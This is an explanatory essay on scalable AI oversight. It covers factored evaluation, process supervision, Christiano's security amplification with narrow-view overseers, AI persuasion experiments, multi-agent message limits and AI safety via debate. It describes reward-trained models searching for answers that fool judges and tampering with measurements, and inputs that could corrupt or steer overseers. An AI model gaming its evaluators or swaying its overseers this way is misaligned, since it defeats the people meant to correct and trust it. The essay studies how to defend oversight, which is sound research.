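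Ought turned the problem into a game with a judge, an honest expert and a malicious expert. The question might be about a long article, and the judge is allowed to read only a few hundred characters of it.

1. The honest expert gives a good answer and the malicious expert gives a bad one.
2. To choose between them, the judge asks subquestions, such as what the best reason is for preferring the first answer, or what the author of the article believes about a certain point.
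3. The honest expert answers each subquestion as well as possible. The malicious expert may offer a bad answer to any of them.
4. The judging of these subanswers follows the same procedure, with further subquestions where necessary.
5. The malicious expert wins if bad subanswers get past the judging and corrupt the choice at the top.

Anyone could answer the question by reading the article. Christiano described the reading limit as artificial, a warm-up for cases where the experts have knowledge they couldn't explain to a single judge in a reasonable time. An answerable question lets the researchers score the method, because they can find out which answer is right and check whether the judge chose it.

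This seems the best reply to the reader. A tree is an inefficient way to answer easy questions, and here they serve only as rehearsal. The tree isn't needed afterwards, since it exists only to choose between two answers.

The weak point is using hidden text to stand in for missing expertise. A judge who has read too little of an article can ask for a quotation, but a quotation won't help someone who has never studied algebra judge a proof about groups. A method that overcomes the first problem may therefore fail on the second. A failure with hidden text would also be hard to interpret, because a real judge could spend all day reading.

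### Imitating answers and rewarding them

The move to factored evaluation also meant that the model would learn from the tree's scores instead of the tree's answers. In imitation learning, the tree answers a question and the model learns to give the same answer. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, the tree scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Stuhlmüller described the switch from dividing tasks to dividing evaluation as the biggest recent change in Ought's experiments. He found imitation easier to explain but thought developers would probably need reinforcement learning to build a competitive system.

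People can often recognise an answer that they couldn't have found, as in the algebra exercise about groups with 15 elements. A tree of outsiders may not produce a solution for a model to imitate, but it can still reward a model that finds one.

Judges' mistakes do more harm when a model is trained by reward than when it is trained to imitate. An imitator copies the tree's errors, while training by reward amounts to a search for bad answers that the tree mistakes for good ones. Suppose one bad answer in 1,000 fools the tree. If the model tries 10,000 bad answers, about ten will earn a full reward, and training will make those ten more likely. The malicious expert in Ought's game stands in for this search, so the game needs one even if nobody expects a model to have bad intentions.

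The same objection applies when people score answers instead of producing them. If one person could score an answer properly, dividing the judging among forty people would produce the same score with more work. Factored evaluation is worth the extra work only when no single judge could properly score the model's answers.

### Keeping the tree

Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) argues that developers should keep tasks divided into steps. It places machine-learning systems on a spectrum. At one end, developers divide a task into steps that people understand and supervise each step directly. At the other, they train the whole system at once to produce good final results.

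A system that answers questions from the web could be at either end of this range. At one end, developers train one model to write search queries, another to pick out relevant passages and a third to summarise them, each using human examples or feedback for that task alone. At the other end, they train a single model to turn questions into answers. In between, they can keep the three models but train the first to write whatever queries lead to highly rated answers.

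Part of Ought's argument concerns tasks that have no usable outcomes, such as forecasts over decades, policy decisions and theoretical research. People trust conclusions about such matters because of the methods behind them. For example, archaeologists can't observe when the first stone tools were made, so they date them by the surrounding sediment, whose iron-bearing minerals preserve a trace of the Earth's magnetic field at the time. The other part concerns safety. If developers reward a very capable system for measured outcomes, it has an incentive to make the measurements look good by any means available, including tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions.

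The reader's objection doesn't apply to this proposal, because the system runs the tree every time it answers a question. A person who doubts the answer can look for the step that went wrong. But the tree has to be small enough to run. Ought's 2018 plan got its power from exponentially large trees, which developers could only approximate by distilling them. Distillation leaves fewer steps for people to inspect, and Ought's 2022 plan depends on that inspection for its safety.

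In Ought's example of a search engine, the developers divide the question of whether a web page is trustworthy into smaller ones, such as whether its author is an expert in the field, and distil the work on each into a separate model. This is a compromise, because people can still follow the upper part of the tree of questions but not the branches below.

A supervisor can check each step while seeing the whole task, just as a teacher can mark every line of a proof with the whole proof in front of her. Isolating the steps helps only if she worries that a line depends on something that isn't on the page.

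Ought acknowledged strong pressure toward training all of a system's parts together, because doing so can almost always improve the system on any single measure. After such training, the parts may no longer do the jobs they were designed for. Systems trained this way had already replaced more structured ones in computer vision and language processing. Dividing work into understandable steps also doesn't make the steps accurate. In a discussion of Elicit, Ought's step-by-step research assistant for scientific literature, Stuhlmüller reported that training on human examples had reduced misrepresentations to about 10%, a rate he called unacceptable.

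### Correct pieces or flawed wholes?

If people can reliably solve the parts of a problem but usually get the whole wrong, developers have to decide whether to train on the parts or the whole. *Guiding Through Complexity* (He, Yin and Peng, 2024) tested this choice with hard mathematics problems from competitions, entrance exams and university-level tests.

The researchers collected 42,274 problems with correct worked solutions. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, split each problem and its solution into two or three easier subproblems. After filtering, 67,328 subproblems remained. In a small sample, the full solutions averaged 13 steps and the subproblem solutions averaged six. To imitate teachers of different ability, the researchers replaced a chosen share of the correct solutions, from none to all, with solutions that ended in a wrong answer. They then trained Llama-3-8B, a small 2024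 model, on either the full problems or the subproblems and tested it on five sets of hard problems.

Training on full problems worked better than training on subproblems on all five tests, even when most of the full solutions were wrong. When 90% of the full solutions and only 10% of the subproblem solutions had wrong final answers, training on full problems still led by about 11 percentage points on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, and by 16.9 points on questions from the Chinese university entrance exam. On several tests, training on full solutions with that 90% error rate also beat training on subproblem solutions that were all correct.

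This is plausible because a solution with a wrong final answer can be mostly right. He and colleagues read 60 wrong solutions from each of several models and counted the illogical or irrelevant steps, excluding steps that reasoned correctly from an earlier wrong number. In GPT-4o-mini's wrong solutions, 11.7% of the steps were bad, or about one and a half in a solution of 13 steps. (The paper is inconsistent about whether GPT-4o-mini or the larger GPT-4o wrote the wrong solutions to the full problems.) Other models had similar rates of wrong answers but made far more bad steps, and their solutions were much worse training material. The table shows results for training on full solutions from three models, each combined with the same subproblem solutions, 10% of which were wrong.

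| Model that wrote the full solutions | Wrong final answers | Bad steps in wrong solutions | Accuracy on MATH after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 80% | 11.7% | 46.8% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 81.7% | 30.2% | 31.2% |
| Command-R, March 2024 version | about 90% | 62.6% | 24.6% |

The three models may also differ in other ways, such as how clearly they write. Adding bad steps to one model's solutions would be a cleaner test, and He and colleagues list it as future work.

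Adding subproblems to the full problems usually helped slightly. When half of the full solutions were wrong, adding subproblem solutions that were 10% wrong raised average accuracy across the five tests from 35.4% to 36.0%. When 20% of the full solutions were wrong, adding entirely correct subproblem solutions raised it from 32.9% to 35.2%. The comparison with 80% of the full solutions wrong is unreliable because the published scores for full solutions alone are identical on all five tests to those for one of the 20% mixtures, which looks like a copying mistake.

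Flawed attempts at whole problems taught the model more than correct answers to the subproblems. This supports the reader's doubts about splitting less than it seems to, because nobody combined the answers to the subproblems. The model practised them as separate exercises and then had to solve whole problems by itself. Training on only the bottom of a tree failed, whereas in amplification the model would learn from the recombined answer at the top.

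The full solutions also included all their working, so the results don't show that questions and answers alone are enough. If anything, the quality of the steps mattered more than the final answers, which fits Ought's argument for supervising process. The subproblems came from solutions already known to be correct, which an overseer with an unsolved problem doesn't have.

He and colleagues tested only imitation, where a model that copies a wrong solution still learns from the good steps in it. There is much less reason to expect training with rewards to be as robust to wrong solutions, because a judge who gives full marks to a wrong answer makes the model more likely to repeat it.

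## Does limiting what an overseer reads make her harder to mislead?

A judge may give full marks to a wrong answer because she made a mistake or because something in the answer swayed her. Christiano's reason for limiting what the overseer reads, and not just dividing her questions, is to protect her from being swayed.

Christiano imagines many copies of one careful person working together. Each copy is corrigible, which roughly means she is honest, tries to help, follows instructions and lets others correct her. A copy may occasionally go wrong by chance. His example is that one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. If ten copies fail independently at that rate, two of them fail on the same day about once in 22 billion days, so a group that lets nobody act alone is much safer than one person.

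Numbers don't help against an input that makes every copy fail. If a clever argument can persuade one copy to sabotage the work, it can persuade the other nine. Christiano calls such an input an attack, and he calls the problem of building a group that is harder to attack than its members security amplification. His proposed solution goes as follows:

1. Attacks on a person have to be fairly complex. Call the complexity of the simplest one kᴬ.
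2. A group can divide any complex question into simpler ones, until it reaches questions of some low complexity k⁰ that nobody can divide further.
3. If k⁰ is lower than kᴬ, the group can keep dividing until everything its members read is simpler than the simplest attack.
4. An attack on the group must therefore be more complex than an attack on a person.
5. A group made of such groups is harder still to attack, and after enough rounds nobody can find an attack at all.

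Suppose an overseer turns against her task whenever she reads the words "not playing solitaire". A group whose members each see only a small part of a document can handle one containing this phrase by passing pointers around. One member learns that a certain sentence denies that something has a certain property, and another looks up the property. The members see the words separately, so nobody reads the whole phrase. An attacker could still try to get the members to write the phrase themselves, so Christiano suggests that they vary their wording at random. He offers no defence against a trigger phrase as common as "one more".

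Arguments are harder to break into parts, because someone eventually has to decide whether they are convincing. Members could ask whether conclusion [x] follows from premises [a] and [b] without opening all three pointers. Christiano worried that some bad arguments might still convince people at every such level of abstraction, though he couldn't think of a plausible example. He later added that this method, which he calls meta-execution, can't provide security on its own, but he still found the basic approach plausible.

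### Measuring complexity

The argument needs a definition of "simpler", and length alone won't do, since a short phrase can be very unusual. Christiano imagines that somebody asks him for a random question and that he may choose it by any method that isn't actively malicious. If µ(Q) is the probability that he comes up with question Q, its complexity is

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

An attack is complex if a well-meaning person would almost never produce it by chance. With logarithms to base 2, a question that such a person would produce once in 1,024 tries has a complexity of 10 bits.

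Half of the time, he chooses by drawing a random question and then picking one of the subquestions that arise in answering it. If each question has N subquestions, the probability of a particular subquestion Q′ satisfies

µ(Q′) > Σµ(Qᵢ) / 2N

The sum covers every question Qᵢ that leads to Q′. The 2 is there because he uses this method half the time, and the N because he then picks one subquestion out of N. His other methods can also produce Q′, so its true probability is higher than the bound.

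For example, "When did [a] happen?" could be a subquestion of "Did [a] help cause the Great Depression?" or "Was [a] a consequence of the Spanish flu?" Its total probability adds up the chances of it coming from either of these questions or from any other question that needs a date.

A subquestion is simpler than the original question Q if its probability is higher. The bound guarantees this when Q contributes at most 1/(2N) of the sum, where N is the number of subquestions per question. If N is 16, that share is 1/32, so someone who saw only the subquestion would have at most a 1 in 32 chance of guessing which question it came from. Since 32 is 2⁵, each subquestion has to discard about 5 bits of information about the original.

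Suppose Q has a probability of one in a billion, which is a complexity of 29.9 bits, and 100 equally likely questions lead to the same subquestion. The subquestion then has a probability above 3.1 in a billion, so its complexity is below 28.3 bits. If only Q leads to it, the bound allows it to be up to 5 bits more complex than Q. This could happen if the subquestion is "Is this argument sound?" followed by the whole argument, in which case dividing the question doesn't protect any overseer from being misled.

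If each level saves 1.6 bits, getting from Christiano's unsafe size of 10³⁰ to his safe size of 10⁸ would take about 45 levels, and a tree with 16 subquestions per question would have around 10⁵⁴ questions at the bottom. The true savings may be larger, because people also come up with simple questions in other ways. But a tree like this would still need distillation to be practical.

Christiano was sure this definition wasn't the right one and expected to find a better one. He thought the better definition would need some guarantee that many different questions lead to each subquestion.

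### Looking for attacks

The definition suggests testing random questions to see whether any of them corrupts a careful person. Christiano estimated that someone who produces a question every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week would produce about 200,000 a year, so ten people would produce 2 million. He suspected that people deliberately looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. A year's work by ten people would then be equivalent to testing between 20 million and 2 billion random questions, a range that includes 10⁸.

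He would have been surprised if such a search had found an attack on a careful overseer who knew about the dangers, and he thought people could probably strengthen her if it did. So he felt fairly safe with 10⁸ inputs. He considered 10³⁰ unsafe, but didn't know where between the two sizes attacks would begin. All of these figures, including the factor of 10 to 1,000, are intuitions and not results of an actual search. At 10³⁰, even the most favourable factor would leave one person about 5 × 10²¹ years of work.

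A search of 10⁸ random questions could find no attack even if one exists, because it would have a 37% chance of missing any particular question whose probability is one in 10⁸. The testers would also have to recognise when an attack had worked, which is easy if the overseer starts deleting files but much harder if she becomes a little too generous towards bad proofs.

### How far text can move a reader

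The evidence about this milder kind of influence is better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI systems and humans could persuade 6,923 people, in four experiments with 18,978 conversations.

In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants whether their partner was human. The researchers compared the changes in their ratings with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table gives the results in percentage points.

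| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect on agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |

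Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They trailed AI conversations from the same experiment by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points after it.

The researchers then made the AI write at the debaters' pace. It averaged 55 words per message instead of 294 and waited about a minute and a half before each reply. Its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6).

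At this pace, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. The share of false claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with readers' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

This is a problem for an overseer who reads long AI-written text. At full speed, the AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, half of what she could read in 15 minutes. When it wrote less than a fifth as much, it still had about 70% of its effect. The coached debaters changed people's views just as much with fewer than five checkable claims per conversation, so the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. The experiment shortened and slowed the messages together, so we can't tell which change mattered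 more.

The experiments don't test the low-bandwidth overseer. Even the slowed AI wrote about 350 words per conversation, while she would see a phrase or perhaps a sentence. The experiments also don't show what happens when people divide the reading. If 20 people each read a twentieth of the claims and each leans slightly in the writer's favour, their combined verdict will lean the same way.

The effect may be a different size for overseers. The participants were paid survey takers with no stake in being right, and policy questions have no agreed answers to score against, so a 13-point shift in opinion doesn't mean a 13-point loss of accuracy. An overseer can check claims with assistants. She also knows that an AI wrote the text, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which labelling messages as AI-written did not make them less persuasive. Knowledge of the issue didn't help much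 either. The AI led human persuaders by 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and by 5.4 among those who knew more.

An overseer could also face a more persuasive AI than the models in these experiments, which were only following a prompt and had not been trained on their readers' verdicts.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to professional canvassers raised it by about 7. So the AI can change what people do as well as what they say they believe. In a follow-up that wasn't preregistered, the AI's effect on policy views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but this fading would do little to protect an overseer who gives her verdict minutes after reading.

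These conversations support the worry that long AI-written text biases its readers. But none of them was an attack in Christiano's sense, so they are weak evidence that any text could make a careful person sabotage her work.

### When every step looks harmless

A group can still do harm even if none of its members ever reads an attack. In one of Christiano's examples, a member asks what the user wants and receives a description of her values. The group then asks which action is best according to that description. Both questions sound reasonable, but the group is now optimizing for an approximate description of her values instead of helping her. If the description leaves out her attachment to her flat, the best plan according to it may be to sell the flat.

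Limiting what people read does nothing about this, and Christiano doesn't claim it does. The overseer has to know which kinds of optimisation are dangerous and avoid asking for them. He thought a sufficiently paranoid person might conceivably be able to do this already, but he was mostly counting on theoretical progress. A narrow view makes the overseer's job harder, because the member who chooses the action may see only a pointer to "these values", with no sign that they are somebody's rough guess.

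He also worried that ideas which spread easily within the group could take on goals of their own. He thought security and reliability amplification could probably deal with this if people applied them to whole groups.

One commenter objected that a hostile input could attack the group as a whole. Trees of short tasks can express any algorithm, so the input could act as a program that the members carry out without any of them noticing anything odd. Similarly, in return-oriented programming, hackers who can't add their own code to a computer chain together fragments of the code already there.

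Saunders added to this objection that members who see very little are badly placed to notice such an input. Narrowing what each person sees may therefore protect them individually but make the group easier to attack. In a later post, *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano accepted that a team might behave badly on exotic inputs even if no member ever saw one, and that security might need additional measures.

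### Can narrow overseers solve hard problems?

Limiting what the overseer reads also leaves her unable to do some tasks, such as translating a sentence that she would have to read whole. Christiano calls the result an impoverished overseer, who can respond only to the billion or so most common questions. He thought this might be acceptable if the group learned to use outside sources, including human experts, and to weigh the benefits against the risk of being misled by them.

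Limiting what an overseer reads would work only if the answers to some set of simple questions are enough to build up any kind of reasoning. Christiano calls such a set a core for reasoning. He gave about even odds that amplification, if it works well, would use a core people understood rather than a messy one learned from humans.

*Towards formalizing universality* tries to define what the group would have to achieve. Roughly, it should be better informed than any computation that is slightly less powerful than itself. Christiano expresses this from the point of view of a judge, whose expectations he writes as 𝔼. If 𝔼¹ stands for the group's expectations and 𝔼² for the computation's, the requirement is that

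𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

X is any quantity with upper and lower limits, and Φ is any reasonably simple fact about the two sets of expectations. For example, if the judge learns only that the group's expectation of X is 10 and the computation's is 20, her own should be 10.

This means the group has to know everything the judge knows, or she would sometimes have reason to overrule it. A group of overseers who each read only a little doesn't know everything she knows, because people have some knowledge they can use only when they read a lot at once. We could instead evaluate the group from the standpoint of a judge who reads equally little at a time, but then we would need a reason to trust her. Christiano recognized that this might beg the question, but thought it was probably all right.

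A commenter thought the sensible default was not to trust such a limited judge. Christiano replied by comparing the judge to a version of you who knows little chemistry. If that version would expect an AI to do good, he argued, you should be fairly reassured, even though the AI might cause a chemical disaster that the real you would have seen coming.

The comparison works if people don't need what the narrow view removes. *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, a reply to Christiano, uses translation as an analogy to ask whether an overseer who sees less would still understand how to help a user and keep that user in control. If she wouldn't, the restriction would destroy the understanding it was meant to protect.

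Christiano thinks people who can receive arbitrarily complex inputs are likely to behave badly on some of them, so returning to high-bandwidth oversight doesn't solve the problem. He wanted a set of inputs small enough for people to behave reasonably on all of them, but rich enough for the group to reason about anything. Nobody has shown that such a set exists.

### Filters and hybrids

Filtering inputs is another way to protect an overseer without limiting how much she reads at once. In a discussion about training AI systems with rewards, one commenter doubted that a system with low-bandwidth overseers could compete with other AI systems, and preferred to filter out strange inputs. The commenter also expected models to replace the human overseer fairly early, once they had learned to divide questions well. A model that learns to imitate her would inherit her weaknesses, though, as Christiano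 had pointed out.

A filter has to recognise attacks to block them, but Christiano wanted a defence that would work even if nobody ever discovered what the attacks were, since the attacker might be smarter than the defenders. Another participant in the same discussion recalled that Christiano was still evenly split between high-bandwidth and low-bandwidth oversight.

A reply to Saunders proposed combining the two. People would first build a system with high-bandwidth overseers, then ask it to design a low-bandwidth system's core for reasoning or to act as that system's overseer. This could help if low-bandwidth oversight is workable but unaided people aren't clever enough to set it up.

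Someone asked why this would be any safer, since the high-bandwidth system might itself become corrupted. One answer was that it would handle fewer inputs for less time, and that people might be able to check a design they couldn't have produced. But a corrupted system could hide an attack in its design that would corrupt the people checking it. The reply was that a tree of 10²⁰ overseers might be very likely to fail, while one of 10¹⁵ might be safe and still large enough to produce a good design.

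That depends on how often overseers become corrupted. If each has one chance in 10¹⁸ of being corrupted, the larger tree would contain about 100 corrupted overseers, while the smaller one would have one chance in 1,000 of containing any. Testing 10⁸ random questions without finding an attack would show only that the rate was probably below about 3 in 10⁸. At that rate, even the smaller tree could contain 30 million corrupted overseers.

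## What is lost when nobody sees the whole question?

When each member of a group reads only a little of the material, the group can lose two things that a single reader of the whole would have. The person who answers may never get some of the information. Members may also be unable to use some of what they know, because they can apply it only to a whole sentence or a whole picture. Better messages can restore the missing information, but they can't replace a skill that nobody can put into words.

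### What a message can carry

Suppose a helper reads a document M and sends a message m to an overseer, who uses it to answer a question whose correct answer is Y. Information theorists measure how much the message reveals about the answer by their mutual information, I(m; Y), the average number of bits by which knowing m reduces uncertainty about Y. If the helper writes the message from the document alone, then

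I(m; Y) ≤ I(M; Y)

By the data processing inequality, a summary cannot contain more information about the answer than the document does, so the best possible answer from the summary is at most as good as the best possible answer from the document. The two are equally good when the summary keeps everything in the document that bears on the answer, and statisticians call such a summary sufficient.

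A sufficient message can be very short. If the task is to find a word in a book, a "no" about half of the book reduces 50,000 words to one bit and loses nothing the person at the top needs. A 130-word summary contains far more than one bit, but it doesn't help catch the lying narrator if it leaves out the trains. Whether a message is sufficient also depends on the question, since the same "no" is useless to someone who wants to know why the protagonist crashed the car.

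The inequality compares ideal readers, who draw every possible conclusion without effort. Real readers have limited time and attention, so a good summary can help them even though it contains less information. For example, the two prime factors of a 200-digit number contain no information that isn't already in the number, but being told them may save you an enormous amount of computing.

Helpers can also add knowledge of their own. The statistician who advises a journal editor draws on training that isn't in the submission, so her one-page reply may be more useful to the editor than the submission. The inequality then applies to the submission and her training together.

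### A contract with one contradiction

Suppose a contract has two halves, each with 1,000 clauses of 25 words, and one clause in the first half contradicts one in the second. At 250 words a minute, one person can read all 50,000 words in 3 hours and 20 minutes, but to notice the contradiction she has to remember the first of those two clauses when she reaches the other.

Now suppose that two helpers each read half of the contract and may each pass ten clauses to a third person, who looks for a contradiction. Neither of the contradictory clauses stands out to the helper who reads it, as with the two remarks about trains in the novel. If each helper picks ten of their 1,000 clauses at random, both contradictory clauses get through with probability 10/1,000 × 10/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. Passing on 100 clauses each raises this to 1%, and 500 each raises it to only 25%. To make sure the third person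 could find any contradiction, each helper would have to convey everything their half commits the parties to, which is nearly the whole half.

The group can avoid losing information by comparing every clause in one half with every clause in the other, which makes a million pairs. Each pair takes 12 seconds to read. At 15 seconds per pair, which leaves three for thinking, the whole job takes about 4,170 hours, or two working years.

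Dividing the contract well greatly reduces the checking time. If somebody first sorts the clauses correctly into 50 equal topics, each topic has 20 clauses from each half, and the two contradictory clauses fall under the same topic. That leaves 50 × 20 × 20 = 20,000 pairs, which take about 83 hours to check. Sorting 2,000 clauses at 15 seconds each adds about eight hours.

The saving depends on contradictory clauses being sorted under the same topic. If each clause has a 90% chance of going under its proper topic, both clauses in a pair are sorted correctly only 81% of the time. Some contradictions also cross topics. "The supplier shall deliver within 30 days of an order" conflicts with "Goods may enter the site only after the annual inspection in January", but someone who sees one clause at a time would probably file the first under delivery and the second under inspections.

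Most of the 83 hours comes from showing people only two clauses at a time. All 40 clauses on a topic come to 1,000 words, which one person can read in four minutes. If fifty people each read one topic, they need 3 hours and 20 minutes in total, the same as the single reader, and nobody has to remember a clause for more than a few minutes. So a narrow view may lose information or add labour, and a good division reduces both the loss and the extra labour.

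### When several agents beat one

Developers who build with AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps, face a similar choice. They can use a single agent, which keeps everything it has read and done in one growing context, or they can split the task among several agents, each of which works in its own context and passes a message to the next.

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, prove that this makes no difference if messages can be of any length, because the agents can simply pass on everything. Once the plan is fixed, then, any advantage or disadvantage comes from shortening the messages. To weigh the two, they use the information bottleneck, a method that scores a message by how much it keeps, less a credit for what is useful:

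I(M; m) − βI(m; Y | X)

A lower score is better. M is the first agent's context, m is the message, Y is what the next agent has to work out, and X is the next agent's own instructions. The number β sets how much useful information counts relative to brevity. A single agent corresponds to a message that keeps everything, with a score of H(M) − βI(M; Y | X), where H(M) is the total information in the context. Subtracting one score from the other shows that the shorter message wins when

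H(M | m) > βΔ(m)

The left side is the number of bits of context that the message leaves out. The term Δ(m) = I(M; Y | X) − I(m; Y | X) on the right is the number of useful bits it leaves out. This is zero for a sufficient message and can't be negative because of the data processing inequality. If a message leaves out 10,000 bits and 50 of them are useful, it is better than the full context when β is below 200.

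Yu and colleagues assume that β is larger for more capable models, because these models can find the relevant information in a long context and so gain less from a short one. The same message might therefore help a weak model and hurt a strong one.

The formula raises a message's score for every bit left out, whether or not that bit would have distracted anyone, and a better score doesn't guarantee a better answer. The researchers never measured β, and they judged the minimum length of a sufficient message from the structure of each task, so their experiments can test the general pattern but not the formula.

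They compared groups of agents with two kinds of single agent. One followed the group's plan but kept everything in view, and the other had no imposed plan. The table gives the group's lead in percentage points with Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5-27B, in that order. All three are small models by 2026 standards, and the last is the strongest.

| Task | What later agents need | Lead over one agent with the same plan | Lead over one agent without it |
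|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores in a text game (ALFWorld) | Where the object is | +19.4, +15.7, +2.3 | 0.0, −1.5, −6.0 |
| Filling a table from web searches (WideSearch) | Almost nothing | +7.9, +6.3, +2.8 | +11.4, +14.1, +2.6 |
| Travel plans, common-sense checks (TravelPlanner) | Mostly local details | +1.1, +18.3, +2.8 | +1.1, +10.0, +4.4 |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | Prices and product details | +8.0, +8.6, −0.3 | +5.0, −5.0, +0.3 |
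| Office tasks (WorkBench) | Exact dates, names and record numbers | −0.5, −8.6, −1.4 | −3.4, −6.2, −3.4 |
| Travel plans, hard constraints (TravelPlanner) | The whole itinerary | +1.7, +16.1, −23.3 | +1.7, +11.6, −17.7 |

The middle columns fit the theory fairly well. Groups did better on the three tasks where a short message is enough, and worse on office tasks, which need more than a short message. On the hard constraints, groups helped the two weaker models but badly hurt the strongest.

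The last column is less favourable to groups, because a single agent often did worse when it had to follow the plan. On household chores, an agent without the plan did at least as well as the group with each of the three models. The models saw worked examples in these tests. Without examples, the group led by 17.9 and 4.5 points with the two weaker models and trailed by 0.8 with the strongest. Some of the differences are also tiny. The 2.3-point lead on household chores amounts to three tasks out of 134.

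One travel request was for a three-day trip from Oakland to Tucson on a $1,400 budget. The designers divided it among agents for transport, accommodation, meals and attractions, and told none of them the budget. With the strongest model, the group planned a trip costing $1,599, while the single agent, which had the same plan but could see the budget, stayed within it. With GPT-4o-mini, the group stayed within the budget by chance. The designers had withheld the figure from the start, so it wasn't lost in messages between agents. Re-grounding would give every agent the $1,400 figure, but the accommodation agent would also need to know how much the flights cost.

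Short messages can also hide mistakes. In one office task, set on Thursday 30 November 2023, a user wanted a deadline of "next Friday", which meant 8 December. With the strongest model, the first agent took the phrase to mean 1 December and passed on only that date, which the second agent entered. The single agent with the same plan could still see the user's words and got the date right.

In a further test, Yu and colleagues deleted the object's location and condition from the messages about household chores. Success fell by only 1.5 points with each of the weaker models and 5.2 with the strongest, presumably because the second agent could search the rooms again. People lose track of long documents too, so short messages might help an overseer much as they helped the weaker models. However, these experiments involved no people.

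### Knowledge that works only on whole sentences

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who questioned Christiano at length about his plan, used translation to illustrate the loss of skill. A bilingual person has come across many English phrases together with their French equivalents and has learned to predict one from the other. She can't inspect what she has learned, only read a sentence and see what translation comes to mind. If 20 people see one word each, they can pass the words around by pointer without losing any, but nobody reads the whole sentence, so nobody uses what they have learned about translating such sentences.

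Dai supposed that an overseer could translate better than the best machine, and asked how a group of narrow overseers could match even the machine. The only way he knew was for them to carry out the machine's arithmetic by hand, each doing the calculation of one artificial neuron without using anything she knew about either language.

Christiano thought that a group could do better by working out what the sentence means and then expressing that meaning in the other language. The two of them discussed a longer version of "Some of the undisciplined children in his class couldn't sit still". Roughly, his procedure for finding the meaning was:

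1. For every way of cutting the sentence in two, ask what each part could mean and how plausible each meaning is.
2. For every pair of meanings, ask what they would mean together and how plausible that is.
3. Answer the questions about the parts in the same way, cutting them into smaller parts.
4. Where this leaves doubt, search a large collection of text for similar constructions.

Even the short version of the sentence has 11 words, and there are 16,796 ways to split it repeatedly into single words. Reusing answers helps a great deal, because the sentence contains only 66 different runs of consecutive words. But each run may have several meanings, and judging how plausible a meaning is requires further questions about its implications. Dai had chosen the sentence for a subtle ambiguity, and Christiano wasn't sure the procedure could find the less obvious reading without searching a very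 large amount of text or working through similar meanings one by one.

Dai also argued that the workers would need an explicit theory of how language works, and in 2018 AI systems could learn to translate but not to do linguistics. The group might have to master a harder skill to reach an easier one, which Christiano accepted as a general restriction on his approach. Mistakes would also be hard to correct. When a customer sends back a bad translation, training can adjust a neural network automatically, but in a huge tree of questions somebody has to find the wrong answer. Another participant suggested starting from the corrected translation and asking, at each level, which subanswers would have to change. Dai replied that several changes might account for the same error.

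Christiano thought that after enough rounds of amplification the system might know no French and only be able to recommend a dictionary. He was still relying on outside sources, in this case human translators, and suggested that the system could store what it learned from them in a form that no overseer had to read. Dai replied that asking a translator brings the original problem back. If the system shows her whole passages, one might corrupt her, and the system would learn from her corrupted answers. If it shows her only fragments, she can't apply her skill, just as the overseer couldn't.

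For translation, Christiano's answer is fairly reasonable, because there are plenty of translated texts to learn from. It is weaker for skills that nobody has recorded in this way, such as sensing that a user wants something other than what she literally asked for. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders concludes that with low-bandwidth overseers, an AI system no longer learns to reason from humans. People would have to work out explicitly how to reason, and the system would learn from that. (Language models can lose accuracy as well when they answer a question in isolated steps.)

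### Arguing down to one pixel

Christiano believed that overseers who see almost nothing could recognise what is in a picture, although this also seems to be a skill that people can't put into words. His evidence was a game, which *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes in detail. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog that is hidden from a judge. One player argues for the right animal and the other for the wrong one. They can say what they like and draw rectangles to show where things are. Each may also reveal one pixel, whose colour neither can fake.

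OpenAI's 2018 announcement, *AI safety via debate*, includes a typical exchange. Alice, who is honest, says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob can't admit this, so he says the green is a blade of grass in front of a dog. Alice replies that grass would also show at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice reveals.

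One pixel each is enough because a player can describe as many others as she wants in words. If Alice gives a false colour for any of them, Bob can reveal that pixel and win. If he doesn't, he in effect admits that she is telling the truth.

Irving and colleagues show how far this can go with a question about prime numbers. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are up to about a million, and how many are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that half in the same way. After 20 halvings a single number remains, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. The players' disagreements lead a debate down one path in the tree of subquestions, whereas amplification has to answer the questions on every path. Christiano thought amplification could do this for a picture by working up the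 tree from individual pixels to "cat".

The contradiction in the contract would be easy to catch in a game like this. A player who has read the whole contract names the two clauses that conflict, and the judge compares them in 15 seconds. But only the judge has a narrow view. The players see everything, so nobody has to choose what to pass on without knowing the rest. The method depends on at least one honest player who has understood the whole.

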